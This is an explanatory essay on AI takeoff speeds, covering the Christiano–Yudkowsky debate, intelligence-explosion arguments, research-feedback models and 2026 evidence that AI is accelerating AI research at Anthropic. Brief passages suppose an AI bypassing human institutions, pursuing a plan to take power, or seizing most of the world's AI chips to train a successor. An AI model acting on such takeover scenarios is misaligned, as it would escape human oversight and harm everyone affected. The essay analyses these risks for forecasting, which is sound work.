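Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. A simple change that would have made them much better engineers could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are likely to adopt such a change early, while the systems are still weak in other ways.

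The AI researcher Rohin Shah offers an analogy in a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student who has never studied abstract algebra may learn it very quickly once they need it for relativity. Their skill in algebra jumps, while their skill in physics, which they have been working on all along, rises steadily.

Christiano expects weaker AI to have large effects before stronger AI arrives. He argued that years before anyone builds a system that could take off in a day, someone would build one that could take off in a month. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% to 4% that he cited as normal in 2021. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three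 chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still evidence about intelligence, whatever evolution was selecting for. A few changes to an animal adapted to chimpanzee life produced one that could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy, so he concluded that there must be designs in which a small addition brings many abilities at once. He also doubted that having most of a technology usually brings a good part of its results. He pointed out that no one who had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin launched a currency a year earlier with a tenth of its transactions.

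Christiano's reply explains why evolution might produce a jump where developers would not, but it relies on developers finding simple improvements promptly. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo gives only a 30% chance that people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. For example, the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them. If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, eventually discovering it could cause a larger jump.

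### Was culture the threshold?

People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they couldn't build a rocket. What changed is the knowledge each generation inherits. Perhaps the crucial difference between humans and chimpanzees is the ability to learn from others, and the rest of the gap accumulated over time.

Small improvements in copying can let a skill be passed on for much longer. Ngo cites research on how skills pass from one learner to the next. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain of learners lasts about 10 people on average, compared with about 20 if the chance is 95%.

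Culture can also have a threshold like a reactor's. Suppose everyone who can make a certain tool teaches two children. If 45% of the children learn, each toolmaker trains an average of 0.9 new ones, and 1,000 toolmakers dwindle to about five after 50 generations. If 55% learn, the 1,000 grow to about 117,000. But another commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills are easier to teach than others. Catching a fish might cross its threshold long before building a house does, so a culture's stock of skills could still grow gradually.

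Language models train on human writing, so they had access to much of human culture from the start. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that learning more about the human case had made him less convinced by it, because the sharp cultural shift wouldn't recur in AI. Yudkowsky replied that the right lesson was to "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up" in AI's history. AI also has advantages over brains, such as being easy to enlarge and connect.

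That is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show how large they will be. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may lack something early humans already had, such as good long-term memory, and that its other abilities will become much more useful once developers add it.

Ngo also objects that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks. An AI that can do five of them cuts the human work from ten hours to five, and one that can do nine cuts it to one, so the AI is valuable long before it can do the whole job. Early humans had no more capable species to do the parts they couldn't manage, which may be why their progress looks so abrupt. Human help makes progress more gradual on jobs that people want done, but people would be much less willing to supply the missing step in an AI's plan to take power, so such a plan could still become possible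 all at once.

### Which quantity should be smooth?

Christiano wanted to measure how fast AI was improving and extrapolate. Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" They went through several candidates:

| Quantity | What Christiano expected | Yudkowsky's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating in Go | Steady gains with time and research spending | May not measure the same thing far above human level |
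| Computing power needed for a given task | A steady fall | May not be relevant to anything important |
| Revenue from AI coding assistants | Under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Competition can keep revenue far below the value produced |
| World output | Growth of 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Regulation and slow adoption may hold it back |

Christiano agreed about Elo ratings far above human level. He attributed AlphaGo's sudden progress largely to a jump in spending when a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected such jumps to become rarer once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive prototype might come from a part of the field where nobody else had spent much.

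World output was the hardest measure to agree on. Yudkowsky argued that by 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day and most of the delay came from approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect the economy. He expected output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass human institutions altogether, which would mean that slow economic growth is not evidence that AI is weak.

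Yudkowsky also allowed that the decisive technology might show no big jump on existing tests at first. A smooth graph can therefore neither refute nor support his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't count surprises as successes without saying in advance what would surprise him.

In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, might refute Christiano's view of current AI. But a jump in how fast a program learns Atari games isn't necessarily a jump in anything developers can sell. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what to measure, one can usually find a smooth curve and the other a sudden change in the same events.

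### Could a far more efficient kind of AI appear?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a sudden takeoff from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is that the human brain's design has to fit into a small genome, yet people with that same design invented farming, science and computers. He thinks the cortex is responsible for most of this ability. Nobody has worked out how the cortex learns, but he describes it as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units.

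Once researchers do, Byrnes expects that training a human-level AI will take about one gaming graphics processor and a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. He expects that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years.

Abundant computing power could make this happen without self-improvement. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or about 600-fold in four years. If Byrnes is right about the thousandth, a developer could soon train the new kind of AI with about 600,000 times the computing power needed to reach human level. Existing data centers could also run enormous numbers of copies.

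Christiano's reasoning suggests that developers would use the extra speed, size and copies earlier, to make up for weaknesses in less capable versions. Byrnes answers that progress is gradual only if something takes a long time to fix, and he can't see what that would be. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned from its own games. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

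A common objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Rob Bensinger anticipated this in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether a cheap human-level algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, regardless of how much impact most innovations have. That is true, but the history of innovation is still evidence about how likely people are to have missed one. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, with exceptions that include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions.

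The brain shows that a learning system can do these things with little energy and data, but not that the method is simple enough for a small team to finish in a few years. The figures of 30 person-years and a single graphics processor are guesses.

### Are brains already close to the limit?

The engineer Jake Cannell uses the brain to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he disputes Yudkowsky's claim that brains are about six orders of magnitude less efficient than physics allows. Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10^−19 joules per operation, which he considers too little for reliable conventional computing. Reversible computers, which avoid the energy loss from erasing information, might work at that level, but they would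 probably have to be much larger, slower or more fragile.

Cannell uses "efficient" to mean that engineers couldn't improve one important feature of the brain without making another worse. A car can be efficient in this sense even though it is far slower than light.

His limit on energy per operation doesn't determine how intelligent a machine can be. A data center can use millions of times as much power as a brain, and better software might need fewer operations. Human brains all use roughly the same power, yet people's abilities differ widely.

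Cannell therefore argues separately that a radically better software design is unlikely to turn up suddenly. His evidence is that evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers have rediscovered the same general methods. This is where he and Byrnes really disagree, because Byrnes thinks researchers have yet to discover the brain's most important method. Even if brains are close to the limit, as Cannell believes, current AI could still be far from it.

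Cannell also estimates how long the next step would take with hardware alone. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and says that all the world's high-end AI chips in 2023 could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If the next level needs ten times as much, training it would take about ten days at the high estimate and under three hours at the low one. To train that fast, the AI would have to take over most of those chips and use them together efficiently. There are more chips now, so training could take less time, but the hundredfold uncertainty in his estimate affects the result more than the number of chips does.

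### Language models up to 2026

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 1.4 points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and about 1.6 points a month between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Meanwhile, the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

An ordinary S-curve can account for both. The odds of success on the freelance projects rose about 27-fold. If the best agent of October 2025 was roughly level with GPT-5, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 would produce that increase on a benchmark with a slope of 0.14, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The results changed abruptly because the models became capable enough for the projects, not because the models changed suddenly.

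A result on ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the missing-piece idea. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain more of its earlier work. This small addition made the model's existing abilities much more useful, but the effect was far smaller than the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

So far the record fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out nearly useless and improve step by step. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than even a very weak human thinker. Since then, AI has passed every human group on science benchmarks, and in November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. Either current methods have produced the general intelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, or much of science doesn't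 need it. Either way, AI became useful for science before any takeoff.

The proof also casts doubt on part of Byrnes's argument. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found, despite a $1 million prize. He also wrote that language models have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge and would be at most a helpful tool in the search for his new kind of AI. If AI can help settle a problem like this one, it could plausibly contribute more to that search than he expected. His main claim survives, because progress in language models can't show whether a better method exists. He proposed testing his view of language models by whether they can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

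Cannell argues that each year of smooth progress is further evidence against foom. In the three years since, progress has stayed smooth, and software efficiency has improved two- to sixfold each year, or about 8 to 200 times in total. Current methods evidently had plenty of room for improvement in 2023, but the gains came gradually, as he expected.

Smooth progress makes it less likely that a threshold lies ahead, but it can also make a jump at the next step more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a threshold somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, equally likely to be in each. The chance of crossing it in the first is 5%. If AI passes through five orders of magnitude without a jump, the chance of a threshold in the remaining five falls to 33%, but the chance of crossing it in the next one rises to 6.7%.

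## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

The best-known argument for foom relies on feedback. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

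His premises don't guarantee an explosion. Each machine could be better than the last, but by half as much each time. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Telling whether the gains grow or shrink requires a unit for measuring them.

### Three attempts to supply the missing premise

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, an AI 10% more intelligent than its designer could build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

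"10% more intelligent" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so 10% more would be 15 points. On the original Rosetta Stone scale, it scores 2.65, and 10% more is equivalent to only about 6 ECI points. The thesis could therefore be true on one scale and false on the other.

Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing important, though the difference in their ability was fairly small. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet they couldn't have designed a computer. Intelligence and the ability to design intelligent machines are therefore different quantities, and the thesis needs a unit for both.

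In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of investment. An AI uses thought to improve itself, which gives it a greater capacity for thought that it can use to improve itself again. He argued that human evolution showed no sign of sharply falling returns. But thought used and ability gained have no common unit, so they can't be compared the way an investor compares dollars invested with dollars earned.

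Bostrom wrote the relationship as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Once the AI does most of the design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to prevent it. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

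Whether recalcitrance rises or falls can depend on the scale used to measure capability. If each year of work adds 50 Elo points to a chess program, recalcitrance is constant in Elo. In Felten's ExpElo, which describes the same games, each year of work multiplies the rating by about 1.3, so recalcitrance falls because each unit takes less effort than the one before.

### Thorstad's objection and what it leaves open

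Thorstad accepts that machines may reach human-level intelligence but thinks nobody has justified the assumption that growth would then stay fast. A thousandfold increase requires ten doublings, and evidence about the first one or two is only weak evidence about the rest. He gives the example of a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth to an infinite population in 2026, when the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

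He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chipmakers' research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and they kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by spending far more.

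He also doubts that better inputs bring proportional gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that anyone who does say so has to define the kind of intelligence they mean and explain why more of it would bring enormous power.

That demand is fair, and none of the three earlier arguments meets it. But falling research productivity isn't enough to stop the feedback. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or about five doublings in transistor counts for each doubling of research effort. If the chips had been doing the research, each improvement in chips would have increased the research effort, and progress would have accelerated even though every improvement was harder to find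 than the last. Costly factories and physical limits would eventually have ended the acceleration, as Thorstad says of any such process.

### One number for the feedback

Modern forecasts use the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency and effort both have a true zero, so r avoids the problem of measuring intelligence directly.

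Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Meanwhile, the amount of research needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten go like this:

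| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Even if r is above 1, progress may accelerate only gradually. With r = 1.2, efficiency must double six times, a 64-fold gain, before the doubling time halves.

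Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 forecast gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both slowdown (r below 1) and acceleration (r above 1). In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with enough uncertainty that the true value could be above 1. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes more cautiously that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

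Estimating r is hard partly because companies have added researchers and computing power at the same time. Suppose that each year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments quadruples. If the efficiency gain is due entirely to the added researchers, r is 1.6, and after full automation each doubling of efficiency would take 0.77 times as long as the last.

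If researchers and compute matter equally, their combined input has been growing 2.8-fold a year, and r for that input is about 1.06. But with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the combined input only 1.4-fold. Each doubling would then take 1.36 times as long as the last. The same historical data are therefore consistent with either continued acceleration or a slowdown.

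### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of compute. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can substitute for extra experiments. Economists represent this with a parameter ρ. If labor and compute are equally important today and compute stays fixed, multiplying research labor by L multiplies the speed of software progress by

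(½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 0, this becomes the square root of L and has no upper limit. When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling:

| Research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 times | 5.7 times |

If ρ is −0.4, even a billion brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress by less than a factor of six. If ρ is −0.2, the maximum speedup is high enough to allow a very rapid takeoff.

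Sceptics of a low ceiling point to the history of the field. Over about 13 years, the compute available for experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labor grew by only three or four. If compute and labor were poor enough substitutes to impose a low ceiling, the shortage of labor should have made extra chips nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them.

People who argue for the ceiling reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments on models close in size to the best ones. The best models have grown along with the supply of chips, so this number may have hardly changed. If so, the history doesn't show what happens when labor grows much faster than the number of experiments.

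If an AI company had the usual chips but its employees thought at a tenth of human speed, most people would expect it to progress much more slowly than its competitors. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefit of faster thinking ended just above human speed. But the benefit could shrink gradually beyond that point, and a company that runs thousands of experiments might already be getting most of it.

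Training a model from scratch takes months, which could be another bottleneck. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this and the shortage of compute. One option is shorter training runs. Greenblatt expects developers in a hurry to prefer smaller, faster models for this reason, so they would use part of each efficiency gain to save time rather than to make the AI smarter.

### How much could software still improve?

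Davidson and Houlden estimated that the best possible software would learn 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the human brain, which learns a great deal from relatively little computation. They got this range by asking people how much each of several kinds of improvement might add, and they describe the estimates as especially speculative.

In their main calculation they lowered the upper limit of the range to 10, because some gains may have been counted twice. A reader then noticed that the individual estimates added up to 14, not 12, and Davidson agreed. The limit affects how far a takeoff goes more than whether it starts. When Davidson reran the forecast with an upper limit of 16, the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years' progress rose from around 15% to around 25%.

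Even the low end leaves considerable room for improvement. Software efficiency has recently grown two- to sixfold a year. At that pace, four orders of magnitude would take 5 to 13 years, and 12 would take 15 to 40. If each order of magnitude adds 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability, as Greenblatt estimates, the total gain would be about 5 to 14 SDs.

### What forecasters expect after full automation

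Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company. He counts research as fully automated when removing all but a handful of the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%. Redwood Research describes the same forecast as about five years of progress at the earlier rate of around 15-fold a year.

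He guesses that the company would start with the equivalent of 20,000 copies of a top research scientist, each working 50 times as fast as a person, which is as much labor as a million scientists. A year later there would be 20 million copies working 200 times as fast, each about 6 SDs beyond the best people. This very fast takeoff would require about 20 doublings in a year, or one every 18 days on average. It would also exceed Davidson and Houlden's lowest limit if the AI started out learning as efficiently as a brain.

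*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century of progress in a decade for technology generally. Its estimate doesn't rely on feedback. As of 2025, the chips available for running AI were growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it tenfold, so AI's total research effort could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. If the two were equal at the start of a year, their total would be 13 times as large by the end. Research could therefore speed up greatly for a few years even if r were below 1, as long as companies kept adding chips.

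The AI Futures Project models AI automating coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out. Some early evidence about taste comes from Anthropic, which compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

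### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster research

Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents became useful. According to TokenFeed, the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If a researcher's projects each take four hours of coding and four hours of other work, AI that makes the coding eight times as fast cuts a project from eight hours to 4.5. The researcher then finishes 1.8 times as many projects and writes 1.8 times as much code. If the researcher instead writes eight times as much code, most of the extra must be going into things that were not worth coding before. Some of it will be useful, such as more thorough experiments, and some will have little value.

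In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model in which other inputs can partly replace coding. If coding took up half the working time, eight times as much code would produce 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

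OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. In September OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities.

### What employees report and what share AI leads

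In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Self-reports like these may be unreliable. In METR's experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) has since found signs that newer tools do speed developers up, but it can no longer measure the effect well because many developers now refuse to take part in a study that requires them to do some tasks without AI. They may be the ones whom AI helps most, so the remaining data probably understate its effect.

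Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, a 90% share would make research ten times as fast and a 99% share 100 times as fast, so the last few percent would matter most. The actual speedup from Claude's 26% could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if its share consists of easy or unimportant tasks.

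### Did progress at Anthropic double?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for more direct evidence. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

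The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

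The change is smaller in public scores. The best ECI score rose only about 1.1 times as fast per month between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes unreleased models.

An index can also rise faster without AI doing the research. Epoch AI links the near-doubling of ECI growth in April 2024 to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The commenter Matheus Popst notes that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suggests that companies may be getting a temporary boost from scaling up new training methods that started very small. The 2024 jump can't explain METR's result, since nearly all of METR's comparison period came after it, but another new method could have a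 similar effect.

METR's finding matters for Anthropic's own threshold, which is met when progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might cross the threshold imminently.

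### From doubled progress to a runaway process

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both chips and software. If each used to contribute half of the growth and chips continue at the same pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers, so tripling it might require nine times as much research labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten times as much.

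Others make the conversion differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives its own estimate and discusses those of the AI Futures Project and Anthropic. Cotra's later figure falls within their range:

| Estimate | How much faster researchers must work for progress to double |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times |
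| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which was about fourfold. According to Cotra, its employees now informally report a gain of about twelvefold, enough to double progress by the first three estimates but not by Anthropic's.

A single doubling in speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. Recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz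 notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The evidence is still compatible with a low ceiling. With ten times as much research labor and fixed compute, software progress would be 3.2 times as fast if there were no ceiling and 2.4 times as fast if the ceiling were 5.7. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish these cases. With 100 times as much labor, the predicted speedups would be 10 times and 3.9 times, a difference that even a rough measurement could detect.
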